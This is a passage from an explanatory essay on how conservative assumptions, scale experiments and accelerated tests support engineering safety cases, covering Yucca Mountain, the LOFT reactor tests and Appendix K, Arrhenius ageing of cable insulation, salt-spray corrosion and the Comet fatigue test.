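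Thure Cerling, a board member, doubted that assuming only oxidising water was conservative. If reducing water lies partly under the mountain, a wetter climate could raise it into the rock above, and a later drier climate could lower it again. Cerling suggested that these alternating conditions might produce colloids, particles small enough to stay suspended in water and carry radionuclides. A model with only oxidising water would leave out this source of colloids.

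The department's contractor, Robert Andrews, replied that its forecast showed the climate only getting wetter during the 10,000 years then regulated, so the water would not fall again. This answered the objection for that period, but regulators later extended the assessment to a million years, leaving far more time for the climate to become drier. Nobody at the meeting demonstrated that the colloids would form, but Cerling's objection still meant that oxidising conditions could not be called the worst case for every radionuclide without further argument.

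### Processes the bound leaves out

A bound on corrosion from trapped oxygen excludes any oxygen that arrives later. From the late 1990s, SKB considered whether meltwater from an ice sheet could carry oxygen down to the canisters. In its 2011 safety assessment, SKB calculated that this could add as much as 6 millimetres of corrosion, about 60 times the depth caused by air trapped in the surrounding clay. Its latest assessment leaves this source out because geological evidence indicates that the rock would use up the oxygen before it reached the canisters. The mass balance was correct throughout, but SKB needed evidence about the rock to judge whether the balance covered all the oxygen.

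A mass balance cannot rule out processes that can breach a canister while removing almost no copper. In stress corrosion cracking, for example, a metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment, and a crack through the wall could let water in. A Swedish court asked about cracking caused by sulphide and about hydrogen making the copper brittle, and SKB had to answer with separate studies.

SKB's reasons for excluding cracking have changed. In 1978, experts generally believed that pure metals could not crack in this way. After researchers observed such cracking in laboratories, SKB argued instead that the conditions that caused it would not occur in the repository. The newer argument has much more experimental support, but the change shows how a bound can omit a process because the prevailing theory is wrong.

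### The dispute over stacked assumptions at Yucca Mountain

A full safety assessment combines many cautious assumptions. At the 2005 meeting, Andrews described several in the Yucca Mountain model.

| Assumption | Why it raises the predicted dose | Evidence that it may be too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Water coats the waste in a breached container whenever the temperature is below boiling | Water lets radionuclides dissolve and escape | Corroding steel inside the container would use up some of the water |
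| Neptunium is always as soluble as at 25 °C | Neptunium dissolves more readily in cooler water | Some data show lower solubility at higher temperatures |
| A wetter climate speeds up water throughout the mountain at once | Radionuclides start moving faster sooner | The change would take time to travel down through the rock |
| Radionuclides enter solid rock only from the major fractures | Less material is delayed inside the rock | A model fitted one underground tracer test only with 45 times more contact area |

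The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board accepted that some conservatism was necessary. But George Hornberger, opening the session, said the Board was concerned that conservative assumptions could hide how scientists expected the repository to perform, and so make it harder to judge what was important. For example, if a model underestimates how much the rock helps, the metal containers will seem to provide most of the protection. Engineers may then improve the containers with money that would have been better spent studying the rock.

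John Garrick, who chaired the board, wanted the department to use probabilities more consistently. He thought that if some wells contained reducing water, the department should assign that possibility a probability in the model instead of ignoring it. Andrews answered that the department could ask ten experts for their estimates, but would probably get a very wide range of models from the same data and then have to defend all of them in its licence application.

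The core of the defence, according to Van Luik, was that the department's policy was never to underestimate the dose. He said the rules allowed conservative assumptions to simplify the analysis and reduce the need for data. Better data were often hard to get. Under natural conditions, tracers would move through the rock too slowly for an experiment, so researchers had flooded it to speed them up, but then could not be sure that the flooded rock behaved like the undisturbed mountain. The department did relax assumptions when it had enough evidence. In the previous year it had reviewed six and found grounds to relax four.

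Andrew Kadak, another board member, said that the board was asking the department to measure its conservatism, not remove it. Kadak proposed running the model once with the scientists' best technical judgements, much as reactor engineers compare a realistic accident calculation with the one used for licensing. Van Luik replied that even a realistic value needs a defensible basis at every step. Kadak then asked Andrews to guess whether the total conservatism was a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, but Andrews declined to speculate.

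Multiplying the separate factors would not reliably give the total, because the assumptions affect different radionuclides and their effects can overlap. If the rock already holds back nearly all of a radionuclide, for example, keeping more of it inside the container makes little difference to the dose. Only a calculation that uses all the realistic values together, as Kadak had proposed, can give the total.

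The defence explains why the licence calculation was conservative, but not why the department could not run a realistic one beside it. A calculation made for insight does not have to meet the standard of proof for a licence. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, had already published a realistic calculation for Yucca Mountain. Van Luik said it gave him some confidence, although the department would not use it in its licence case. ASTM now recommends this kind of comparison, noting that more realistic analyses can give insight into the safety margins of bounding ones.

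A realistic calculation could have shown which assumptions produced most of the margin and therefore most needed checking. It would not have proved that the model was conservative, because it could have left out the same things the model did. Without such a calculation, the department could defend many of its assumptions one at a time, but its own expert could not say to within a factor of 100 how conservative they were together.

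The *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction* contrasts the later history of this model with SKB's. The Swedish programme understood its underground environment fairly well from the start and relaxed some early assumptions as it learned more about corrosion. At Yucca Mountain, researchers kept finding that conditions might be harsher than they had thought, and the model tended to become more conservative. The Yucca Mountain programme effectively ended before the container model in its licence application had received a rigorous review.

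## System experiments: the reactor cooling accident

The Yucca Mountain assessment covered 10,000 years, but the hottest part of a reactor cooling accident is over within minutes. Engineers can therefore stage such an accident on a smaller system and compare the results with a model's predictions. American researchers did this with a small working reactor in the 1970s and 1980s. By then, regulators had written a deliberately conservative model of the same accident into law.

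### The accident and the temperature limit

Reactor fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding, and water flows past them under high pressure to carry the heat away. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water escapes. Reeder and Berta, in *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility*, describe the case that engineers considered most severe, in which a main pipe shears completely between a pump and the reactor vessel. Water pours out of both ends, the pressure drops and the remaining water starts to boil. Flow through the core slows, stops or reverses. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat, and heat already stored in the fuel spreads into the cladding. An emergency system then injects water to refill the vessel and cover the core again.

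Models of this accident predict the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature anywhere in the cladding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the calculated peak to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). At such temperatures, the zirconium in the cladding reacts quickly with steam. The reaction releases more heat, produces hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. In the notation used earlier, Y is the real peak, M is the calculated peak and L is 2,200 °F.

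### The assumptions in Appendix K

In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission issued rules for calculating M, in Appendix K to Part 50 of its regulations. The NRC replaced the commission in 1975, and its staff later counted about 40 required or acceptable features in the appendix. The table lists some of the main pessimistic ones, taken from the government's online text, eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*.

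| Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|
| The reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power | Instruments may read the power slightly low |
| Decay heat is 1.2 times the value in a draft standard from 1971, for a reactor that has run forever | Data on decay heat were uncertain, and a long run builds up the most radioactive material |
| Cladding oxidises at the rate given by the Baker-Just equation of 1962, and steam never runs short | Oxidation releases heat, and a high rate overstates it |
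| All emergency water injected during the early "bypass" period is lost | Escaping steam may sweep the water out of the break before it reaches the core |
| Once cladding dries out, efficient boiling cannot resume there until the core refloods | Early rewetting would remove much of the stored heat |
| Only steam cools the core when the water rises by less than an inch a second | Droplets carried by the steam would improve the cooling |
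| The most damaging single failure of emergency equipment has occurred | Equipment may fail when it is needed |

The assumption about lost water came from early tests around 1970 on Semiscale, a small rig in Idaho with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. In those tests, most of the emergency water flowed around the top of the vessel and out of the break without reaching the core.

Some features of Appendix K are not worst cases. The largest outflow does not always give the hottest cladding, so modellers have to try at least three discharge rates and extend the range until they find the highest cladding temperature. For heat transfer after the cladding dries out, they may use the average of the experimental data, although many measurements will show poorer cooling. M was therefore conservative only if the pessimistic features outweighed the others.

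### Breaking the pipe in a small reactor

In the mid-1970s, the Semiscale rig in Idaho had about 40 electrically heated rods and a power of 1.6 megawatts. It could reproduce the flow of water and steam, but electric rods store and release heat differently from nuclear fuel. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), also in Idaho, had a 50-megawatt nuclear reactor with 1,300 fuel rods. By comparison, each reactor at the Zion power station in Illinois had 39,372 rods and a power of about 3,540 megawatts.

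LOFT's designers tried to keep the ratio of water volume to power the same as in a large plant. One working loop of pipes represented the three unbroken loops of a power station, and another ended in two fast-opening valves that simulated the break. LOFT held 7.6 cubic metres of water, about a forty-fifth as much as the Trojan plant in Oregon. But not everything could shrink in proportion. The core was still about half the normal length, and Reeder and Berta note that the ratio of surface area to volume was distorted.

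In December 1978, LOFT's operators opened the valves with the reactor at half power. The cladding heated as predicted and peaked at 960 °F. After about five and a half seconds, it began to cool rapidly as water rewetted the whole core. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) explains why. At first, cold water rushed out of the break faster than the pumps could replace it. After about 3.4 seconds, hotter water reached the break and began to boil there, which reduced the outflow. The pumps were still pushing cold water in through the unbroken loop, so more water now entered the vessel than left it, and the surplus rose through the core.

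The computer model had predicted too large an outflow and almost no flow at the top of the core. Leach and Linebarger (1979), in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, changed three numbers that governed the outflow, and the model then reproduced the rewetting. When they used the adjusted model to predict the next test, at higher power, it missed the rewetting again.

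The models had erred in the safe direction because they left out a process that cooled the core. As with the invented metal whose protective film was missing from the model, the question is whether the protection will always be there. The LOFT team investigated this in June 1982 with a test called L2-5. They disconnected the flywheels that normally keep the pumps turning for a while after shutdown, then switched off the pumps within a second of the break. The early rewetting did not occur, and the peak temperature was nearly 300 °F higher than in a similar test with the pumps running.

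A later test, LP-LB-1, combined this rapid loss of pumping with higher power and less emergency water. The power figures in the table are for the hottest part of the fuel.

| Test | Power (kW per metre of rod) | Pumps | Measured peak | Calculated peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2 | 26 | Running | 960 °F | Too high (before the test) |
| L2-3 | 39 | Running | 1,186 °F | About 1,310 °F (after the test) |
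| L2-5 | 40 | Stopped early | 1,479 °F | 1,488 °F (before the test) |
| LP-LB-1 | 52 | Stopped early | 1,810 °F | About 1,700 °F (after the test) |

Even the hottest of these tests stayed 390 °F below the limit. Modro and colleagues concluded that the early rewetting would occur unless the pumps lost power at the moment of the break and were also disconnected from their flywheels. They expected the same of commercial plants. Appendix K's ban on assuming rewetting would therefore add a real margin in most such accidents. The bypass assumption was also pessimistic, since LOFT lost only a small part of its emergency water through the break.

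The calculations were less reassuring than the measurements. The predicted peak temperature for L2-5 was only 9 °F too high, but the peak came much too early and the calculation missed a flow of water that cooled the upper core from above, so the close agreement was partly luck. For LP-LB-1, modellers knew the actual starting conditions and still calculated a peak about 108 °F too low, a non-conservative error.

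The measured temperatures may also have been too low. LOFT's thermometers were welded to the outside of the cladding, where they could act as small cooling fins. Modro and colleagues concluded from separate experiments that the rewetting was real but the thermometers had lowered the measured peak temperatures. Nobody had yet settled how large a correction to apply.

These calculations also came from models meant to be realistic, not from Appendix K. The case for Appendix K therefore depends on experiments, which show roughly how accurate the realistic models are, and on calculations for full-size plants, which show that Appendix K gives higher temperatures than those models do. No experiment in a power station has tested that difference between the models.

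Leach and Linebarger tried to relate LOFT to Zion by running their adjusted model for Zion. The results closely resembled the LOFT measurements, so they concluded that LOFT was a good scale model and that Appendix K was more conservative than people had thought. But the same model had failed to predict rewetting in LOFT, so this resemblance is weak evidence about what Zion would do.

### The 1988 rule

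By 1988 the NRC had enough research to offer an alternative to Appendix K. Its *Compendium of ECCS (Emergency Core Cooling Systems) research for realistic LOCA* cites 736 references. The new rule (Federal Register, 1988) lets operators use a realistic model if they estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC considered the 95th percentile of the calculated results high enough. Operators may also keep using Appendix K indefinitely.

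The NRC argued that the old method could lead to poorer emergency systems and operating procedures, because it did not show what would actually happen. The method also restricted the power of some reactors and made electricity more expensive. One critic replied that the change was only about saving money and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC answered that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty, so they can be reduced when uncertainty falls. It judged the extra risk from a 5 per cent increase in power to be negligible.

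The critic also objected that full-scale data on emergency water bypassing the core were not yet available. One full-scale test had already shown more margin than the small-scale tests had suggested, and the NRC expected the remaining tests only to reduce the uncertainty.

Many approved models used the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for how well steam and water cool hot cladding. Research had shown that it overstates the cooling under some conditions, which makes the calculated temperature too low. The NRC allowed existing models to keep the formula because comparisons with realistic codes showed that these models were still conservative overall.

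A conservative error can hide a non-conservative one in this way, and the rule includes a safeguard. If later changes to a model lower its calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more, the operator may no longer use the formula where it overstates cooling. Otherwise, operators could remove the pessimistic assumptions that had compensated for the overstated cooling and use the lower result to justify running the reactor at higher power.

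Some companies wanted to report only errors that made a model less safe. The NRC refused, because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. It also requires operators to add up the sizes of errors without letting them cancel. If one correction raises the calculated peak temperature by 40 °F and another lowers it by 40 °F, the total is 80 °F. That exceeds the 50 °F threshold, so the operator has to report it within 30 days. The NRC admitted that it had chosen this threshold largely by judgement.

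### Why analysts run the model 59 times

A realistic model has many uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat and the rate of flow through the break. Analysts often draw a value for each at random from its estimated range, run the model, and repeat with new values. They want to find a temperature at least as high as 95 per cent of all possible results.

Let T be the true 95th percentile of the model's results, which nobody knows. Any one random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below T. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fall below T is 0.95ⁿ. For 58 runs this is 0.051, and for 59 runs

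0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049.

With 59 runs, therefore, analysts can be just over 95 per cent confident that the highest result is above T. They compare that result with 2,200 °F. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, which helps when each run is slow. But 59 runs are enough for only one output, and using the highest result for each of three outputs, such as temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, takes 124 runs for the same joint confidence.

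Analysts also have to accept the first set of runs. If they do two sets of 59 runs and keep the one with the lower maximum, the chance that this maximum is below T almost doubles, from 4.9 to 9.5 per cent.

A more serious limitation is that T describes the model's results, not real accidents. Random sampling covers the uncertainties that analysts put into the model, but an error shared by every run shifts all the results together, and more runs would not reveal it. Suppose the highest of 59 runs is 2,120 °F, and every run is 108 °F too low, as the model was at the peak of LP-LB-1. The corrected figure would be 2,228 °F, which is over the limit.

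Experiments can expose shared errors, and analysts can then add a correction. For example, *Bias in Peak Clad Temperature Predictions* (Rohatgi, Neymotin and colleagues, 1990) studied the bias caused by uncertain modelling of two processes: emergency water bypassing the core and gas dissolved in the water. But analysts can only correct for processes they know about.

### Effects that the conservative model missed

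In June 2002, NRC researchers sent colleagues *Research Information Letter 0202, Revision of 10CFR50.46 & Appendix K*, a review of possible changes to Appendix K. Most of it concerned pessimistic assumptions that the agency might relax, but it also included an 11-page attachment titled "Appendix K Non-Conservatisms". Three effects that Appendix K models missed or understated have received particular attention.

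**Boiling in the downcomer.** Emergency water flows down the downcomer, the gap between the vessel wall and the core, and its weight pushes water up into the core. The thick steel wall is still hot and can boil some of this water. A column full of bubbles weighs less, so the core refloods more slowly and the cladding has longer to heat up.

**Fuel relocation.** Hot cladding can swell and burst. Pieces of cracked fuel from higher up may then fall into the swollen section, so more fuel heats the same length of cladding. Appendix K requires modellers to include the swelling and the extra oxidation after a burst, but does not mention the movement of fuel.

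Uranium dioxide fuel conducts heat less well the longer it spends in a reactor, so at the same power it runs hotter and has more stored heat to release into the cladding when the pipe breaks. For a solid cylindrical pellet with constant conductivity k, the temperature difference between the centre and the surface is q ÷ (4πk), where q is the power per metre. At 39.4 kilowatts per metre and a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per kelvin, the difference is about 1,045 °C. If the conductivity falls by 20 per cent, the difference rises to about 1,306 °C. Older fuel usually runs at lower power, which offsets some or all of this increase.

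Appendix K already requires modellers to calculate the conductivity "as a function of burn-up", meaning how much energy the fuel has produced. Many older fuel models nevertheless left out the decline in conductivity with burn-up, because their developers had little data from heavily used fuel. The NRC warned operators about this in information notices in 2009 and 2011.

LOFT did not test any of these effects severely. Its fuel had spent far less time in a reactor than most fuel in a power station, so it had lost little conductivity. The cladding apparently did not burst in the four tests in the table, so fuel had little opportunity to collect in a swollen section. Water covered LOFT's short core again within about 70 seconds, whereas downcomer boiling matters most when reflooding takes longer. A whole-system experiment can reveal unexpected interactions, as the rewetting showed, but only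 among processes that its materials, size and duration allow.

### Whether the margin was large enough

For a model that keeps all of Appendix K's pessimistic assumptions, the margin probably covered the omitted effects. LOFT showed that some of those assumptions leave out powerful cooling that actually occurs, and the NRC's realistic calculations gave much lower temperatures than Appendix K. But the margin varies between plants, and the effects can reinforce one another. For instance, slower reflooding gives cladding more time to swell, which makes fuel relocation more likely. No experiment has combined all three effects in a full-size reactor.

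A realistic model has less margin to absorb an omission, because its developers have removed much of the pessimism. The NRC's 2011 notice concerned the effect of lost conductivity on realistic models. Developers of these models need to find and include such effects, whereas an Appendix K model may remain conservative without them.

Operators can also use up a margin once they know it is there. In 2000 the NRC allowed them to assume less than the extra 2 per cent of reactor power if they could show that their instruments were accurate enough (NRC, *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, 2000). This change was well founded, because better instruments reduce the uncertainty that the 2 per cent was there to cover. But the margin had also been available to cover unrelated errors, which better instruments do not reduce.

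Relaxing more of Appendix K would raise the same problem on a larger scale. The 2002 review considered adopting a newer standard for decay heat, using different oxidation equations, and ending both the NRC's ban on early rewetting and its steam-only rule. The original versions of all four requirements were still in force on 13 August 2026, according to eCFR. Fuel relocation remains an issue as companies seek to use fuel for longer. ANT International's *Loss of Coolant Accident, LOCA* (2025) covers the effect of relocation on peak cladding temperature and the NRC's recommendations for fuel used for longer. It also describes a Swedish approach that aims to prevent the cladding from bursting, which would make the safety case depend less on predicting where broken fuel goes.

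## Accelerated tests

Engineers can reproduce the hottest part of a reactor cooling accident in minutes, but the plastic insulation on the reactor's cables has to last for decades. Swedish nuclear plants aim to run for up to 80 years, which is too long to test a cable in real time before approving it. Engineers instead age samples in a hot oven for weeks or months. To estimate how long the insulation will last in the plant, they multiply the oven time by an acceleration factor, which is how many times faster the material ages in the oven than in the plant. If the true factor is smaller than the one they used, the cable may fail sooner than they predicted.

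### Ways to speed up ageing

The simplest way to accelerate a test is to use the product more often. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about 10 months. Engineers can also raise the temperature, humidity, mechanical load, voltage, or concentration of a corrosive chemical. The humidity and concentration figures in the table are invented, and the others come from Escobar and Meeker.

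| What engineers raise | Usual acceleration factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Test rate ÷ service rate | 112 loads a week instead of 8: factor 14 |
| Temperature | Arrhenius formula, explained below | Glued electrical part at 120 °C instead of 50 °C: factor 13 to 46 |
| Relative humidity | (Test humidity ÷ service humidity)ⁿ | 85 per cent instead of 50, if n = 3: factor 5 |
| Load or voltage | (Test load ÷ service load)ⁿ | Generator insulation at 170 volts per millimetre instead of 120, with n = 9: factor 23 |
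| Concentration | (Test concentration ÷ service concentration)ⁿ | Ten times as much sulphide, if n = 1: factor 10 |

The exponent n has to be estimated from experiments, and small errors in it can change the result considerably. For the generator insulation, an exponent of 7 would give a factor of 11, and 11 would give a factor of 46. Engineers tested 75 specimens of it at five voltages for nine months. None of the 15 specimens at the lowest voltage failed, so the estimate of n depended mostly on failures at 190 volts per millimetre and above, although the insulation was meant to work at 120.

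### The Arrhenius formula

Heat is one of the most common accelerators. In the 1880s the chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed that the rate of a reaction is proportional to exp(−E/kT). Here T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that molecules need in order to react. Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in service gives the acceleration factor:

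F = exp[(E/k)(1/T_service − 1/T_test)].

For a test at 90 °C and service at 25 °C, the temperatures are 363.15 and 298.15 kelvins, and the difference between their reciprocals is 0.00060 per kelvin. If the activation energy E is 0.9 electronvolts (eV), then E/k, where k is Boltzmann's constant, is about 10,440 kelvins. Multiplying E/k by the difference gives 6.27, and exp(6.27) is about 530, so one year in the oven is equivalent to about 530 years of service. If E is 0.6 eV, one year in the oven is equivalent to only about 65 years of service.

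An engineer who is unsure of E should therefore assume a low value when extrapolating from a hot test to cooler service, because a low value gives a shorter predicted life. If the test is cooler than service, the cautious choice is a high value. Suppose a metal loses 1 micrometre a year in a test at 60 °C, and a container made of it will start at 90 °C and later cool to 25 °C.

| Assumed E | Predicted loss per year at 90 °C | Predicted loss per year at 25 °C |
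|---|---|---|
| 0.6 eV | 5.6 µm | 0.086 µm |
| 0.9 eV | 13.3 µm | 0.025 µm |

A cautious estimate uses the higher E for the hot period and the lower E for the cool period. An analyst who uses one value for both will underestimate corrosion in one period unless that value is exactly right.

Swedish nuclear plants have a standard rule for ageing tests on plastics and rubber. If a material's activation energy is unknown, engineers assume 0.8 eV, and they may not use an acceleration factor above 250. *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies* (Jacobson and Celina, 2026) compared the rule with activation energies that the NRC had compiled in 2025. About 13 per cent of the relevant values were below 0.8 eV. Among values measured below 100 °C, which is closer to service temperatures, the share was 37 per cent. Knowing the type of plastic does not narrow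 the range much, because the values for crosslinked polyethylene, a common cable insulation, ranged from about 0.7 to 2.8 eV.

Under the Swedish rule, 2.4 months in the oven can represent 50 years, an acceleration factor of 250. If the material's true E is 0.6 eV rather than the assumed 0.8 eV, the factor is 250^(0.6/0.8), or about 63, and the same test represents less than 13 years.

Jacobson and Celina recommend assuming an activation energy of about 0.73 eV for unknown materials. But if engineers lower their assumed value to this and keep the acceleration factor of 250, the test temperature for service at 50 °C rises from 127 to 137 °C, which increases the risk of reactions that would not occur in service. They therefore also recommend a maximum factor of 100, a ceiling of 120 °C and tests at two temperatures. At a factor of 100, a 50-year qualification would take six months.

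Some specialists would consider even an acceleration factor of 100 large. Escobar and Meeker cite Evans, who said in 1991 that factors of 10 were reasonable but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". By contrast, a 1974 American standard allowed 100 hours of ageing to represent 40 years, a factor of about 3,500.

### The test has to speed up the same mechanism

The formula is useful only if the material ages by the same mechanism at both temperatures. A fertilised egg rots at 25 °C, hatches at about 40 °C and becomes hard-boiled at 100 °C, so nobody can measure how fast an egg rots by boiling it. ASTM requires modellers to account explicitly for any change of mechanism that the test conditions cause. Developers who test an AI system with weakened safeguards similarly assume that the behaviour they provoke could also occur in normal use.

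Harsh test conditions sometimes cause a new kind of failure. Engineers tested insulation for electromagnets at five electric field strengths between 100 and 361 kilovolts per millimetre. At the highest, the specimens failed in a new way, probably because heat built up inside them, so Escobar and Meeker left those results out of their analysis. In a test of light-emitting diodes, a new type of failure appeared at the highest combination of temperature and current. Engineers initially included those data and calculated physically impossible lifetimes for normal use.

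A failure that the test hides is more dangerous. Meeker and Escobar (1998), in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, warned about extrapolating from harsh conditions. One pitfall is that an early failure can mask a later one, for example when a device has two possible faults with different activation energies.

| | Activation energy | Time to failure at 90 °C | Time to failure at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
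| Fault A | 0.9 eV | 0.1 years | 53 years |
| Fault B | 0.4 eV | 1 year | 16 years |

At 90 °C every device fails from fault A long before fault B can appear. Engineers see only fault A and predict a life of 53 years, but in service fault B breaks the device after 16 years. Adding a test at 70 °C would not reveal the problem, because fault A still comes first and the results would fit the Arrhenius formula perfectly. Fault B comes first only below about 44 °C, where the engineers would have to wait about six years for a failure.

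The hidden fault has the lower activation energy, so cooling slows it less than fault A. The same applies to two chemical reactions that damage a material side by side. As the temperature falls, the reaction with the lower activation energy does a growing share of the damage, and the material ages faster than predicted from the hot tests. Extrapolations from hot to cool therefore tend to be non-conservative when processes compete in this way. Celina, Gillen and Assink (2005) reviewed evidence for this effect in polymers, such as plastics and rubbers, in *Accelerated aging and lifetime prediction*.

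Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos (2013) also warn against ignoring the time a product spends idle. The washing-machine bearing may rust between loads, and running the machine 16 times a day leaves little time for rust to form. They also warn against testing a whole system at once, since its parts may age at different rates in the test and need different acceleration factors. Jacobson and Celina report that, for equipment made of several plastics, engineers often use the lowest E among them.

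In a highly accelerated life test, engineers break a product to find its weak points. These tests help engineers improve designs, but they are a poor basis for predicting a product's lifetime, because engineers choose the stresses to cause failures quickly and usually have no formula that relates them to normal use. Engineers can even waste money fixing a fault that would never have occurred in service.

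One statistical pitfall is dividing specimens equally between stress levels. The mildest level needs more specimens because few fail there, and those failures are the most informative about normal use. In one well-planned test of an electronic device, engineers put 100 units at 40 °C, 20 at 60 °C and 15 at 80 °C. The other statistical pitfall is misunderstanding how two stresses interact. For a test that varied both temperature and current, analysts added an interaction term to their formula, which improved its fit to the data. But when extrapolated, the formula predicted shorter lives in normal use than under the test conditions.

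### Testing the extrapolation with oxygen

Kenneth Gillen, Mathias Celina and their colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States looked for a way to check the Arrhenius formula at temperatures where rubber ages too slowly for ordinary tests. *Limitations of the Arrhenius Methodology* (Gillen, Celina and Clough, 1998) describes how they aged samples of EPDM, a synthetic rubber used for seals, in ovens and measured changes in stretchiness, stiffness, density and sealing force. The results between 111 and 155 °C fitted the Arrhenius formula with an E of 1.2 eV. The coolest test took about two years. Extending the fit to room temperature gave a predicted life of 55,000 years.

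They then measured how much oxygen the rubber consumed, which is a more sensitive test. Rubber in air deteriorates mainly by reacting with oxygen, and it usually loses its mechanical strength after only 1 or 2 per cent of the polymer has oxidised. Using gas chromatography, which separates and measures gases, they could detect consumption of less than 10⁻¹³ moles per gram per second, or about 0.1 milligrams of oxygen per gram of rubber in a year. This let them study temperatures at which the rubber would take more than a century to fail.

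Some oxygen measurements used the same temperatures as the mechanical tests. At 111 °C and above, oxygen consumption and mechanical damage changed with temperature in the same way, which suggested that both depended on the same chemistry. But below 111 °C, the activation energy for oxygen consumption fell to about 0.85 eV.

Using 0.85 eV for the step from 111 °C to room temperature reduces the predicted life from 55,000 years to about 2,500. The original extrapolation was too optimistic by a factor of more than 20, although both figures far exceed the 50 years the seal has to last. If the first prediction had been 100 years, the same change in E would have reduced it to less than five years.

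Other rubbers behaved differently. For a neoprene, the Arrhenius line stayed straight down to room temperature. A nitrile rubber also appeared to follow the Arrhenius formula reasonably well, but Gillen reported in *A test of the Arrhenius extrapolation assumption for a nitrile rubber* a slight drop in activation energy below 52 °C, from about 0.95 to 0.78 eV. A drop of that size would make the predicted life at 23 °C too long by a factor of about 1.8. According to Jacobson and Celina, nobody can yet predict from a polymer's type whether its line will bend, and changing a single additive may affect whether it does.

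Engineers want to know when a seal will leak or a cable will crack, but no universal formula converts oxygen consumption into mechanical damage. The Sandia team confirmed the link between the two only at temperatures where it could measure both. The same amount of oxidation may do more mechanical damage at a lower temperature, particularly in partly crystalline plastics. Engineers can therefore use oxygen data to test whether the chemistry speeds up as expected, but they still need mechanical evidence to predict how long a part will last.

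### Salt spray and outdoor corrosion

In a salt-spray test, a cabinet surrounds metal samples with a fog of 5 per cent salt water, usually at 35 °C. Manufacturers have used such tests for decades to compare metals and protective coatings. The number of hours in the cabinet that is equivalent to one year outdoors depends on the metal.

ISO 9227, the international standard for the test, specifies how much bare metal a properly working cabinet should remove in 48 hours. The target is about 70 grams per square metre for steel and about 50 for zinc. Dividing each figure by the metal's density gives a depth, which can be compared with the outdoor rates in ISO 9223. The table uses the ISO 9223 range for places with medium corrosivity, such as many towns.

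| | Loss in 48 hours of salt spray | Loss in the first year outdoors | Time outdoors for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 9 µm | 25 to 50 µm | 2 to 4 months |
| Zinc | 7 µm | 0.7 to 2.1 µm | 3 to 10 years |

The acceleration factor is roughly 30 to 65 for steel, but 600 to 1,800 for zinc. Outdoors, zinc dries between showers and reacts with carbon dioxide to form a protective layer. The test's constantly wet fog prevents this layer from forming properly.

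For the lifetime of a zinc coating, this error is in the safe direction, but it becomes harmful when someone uses the test to choose between coatings. The cabinet has no sunlight, so zinc could do worse in the test than a paint that resists salt fog but breaks down in sunlight, and that paint might fail first outdoors. The American standard for the test, B117, states that salt-spray results alone have seldom correlated with performance in natural environments. Newer tests restore some of the missing processes by alternating salt, drying and sometimes ultraviolet light.

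### The Comet's fatigue test

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, one after 1,290 pressurised flights and the other after 900. The public inquiry concluded in 1955 that metal fatigue in the cabin had caused the first crash and could also explain the second. Pressurising the cabin stretched it on every flight, and repeated stretching can crack metal under loads that it would easily survive once.

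De Havilland had tested for this by repeatedly raising the pressure inside a front section of the fuselage to the working value, as would happen on each flight. The section survived about 18,000 cycles, 14 times as many as the first lost aircraft had flown and 20 times as many as the second, before a crack spread from the corner of a window.

However, the engineers had already used the same section for strength tests. They had raised the pressure above the working value on about 30 occasions, sometimes to twice that value. These overloads probably lengthened the section's fatigue life, although they seemed to make the test more conservative because the section had been loaded more heavily than any aircraft in service would be.

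Stress concentrates at the corners of windows, so the overloads permanently stretched the metal there while the metal around it stayed elastic. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched area. This leftover compression offset part of the tension in every later cycle. As a hypothetical example, suppose normal pressure would put the corner under 300 megapascals of tension, and the overload left 100 megapascals of compression. The peak tension would fall to 200 megapascals. If fatigue life varies with the inverse fifth power of the peak tension, the metal would last 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as long.

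After the crashes, investigators at Farnborough put a Comet from airline service into a water tank and repeatedly pressurized its cabin. The cabin failed after about 3,060 cycles, including some 1,230 real flights before the test. De Havilland's specimen had lasted almost six times as long. The aircraft in the tank was a far better guide to service life, but it still lasted more than twice as long as one of the lost aircraft and more than three times as long as the other. Fatigue lives vary widely even between similar structures, and testing a single specimen cannot show how much.

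### Why a harsher test may be less conservative

A test may expose a material to more heat, salt or load than it would meet in use and still cause less of the relevant damage. The Comet overloads protected the metal, and other harsh conditions can suppress the process that would damage a material in use.

In a hot oven, rubber and plastic can use up oxygen faster than it diffuses in from the air. According to Jacobson and Celina, the activation energy for diffusion is usually below about 0.5 eV. Raising the temperature from 50 to 140 °C speeds up oxidation about 660 times if its activation energy is 0.83 eV, but speeds up diffusion less than 60 times. The surface then ages much more than the inside. At lower service temperatures, oxygen has time to reach the inside, so a thick part may age throughout. If engineers judge the part by a property that depends on its whole thickness, the oven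 test may make it look more durable than it is.

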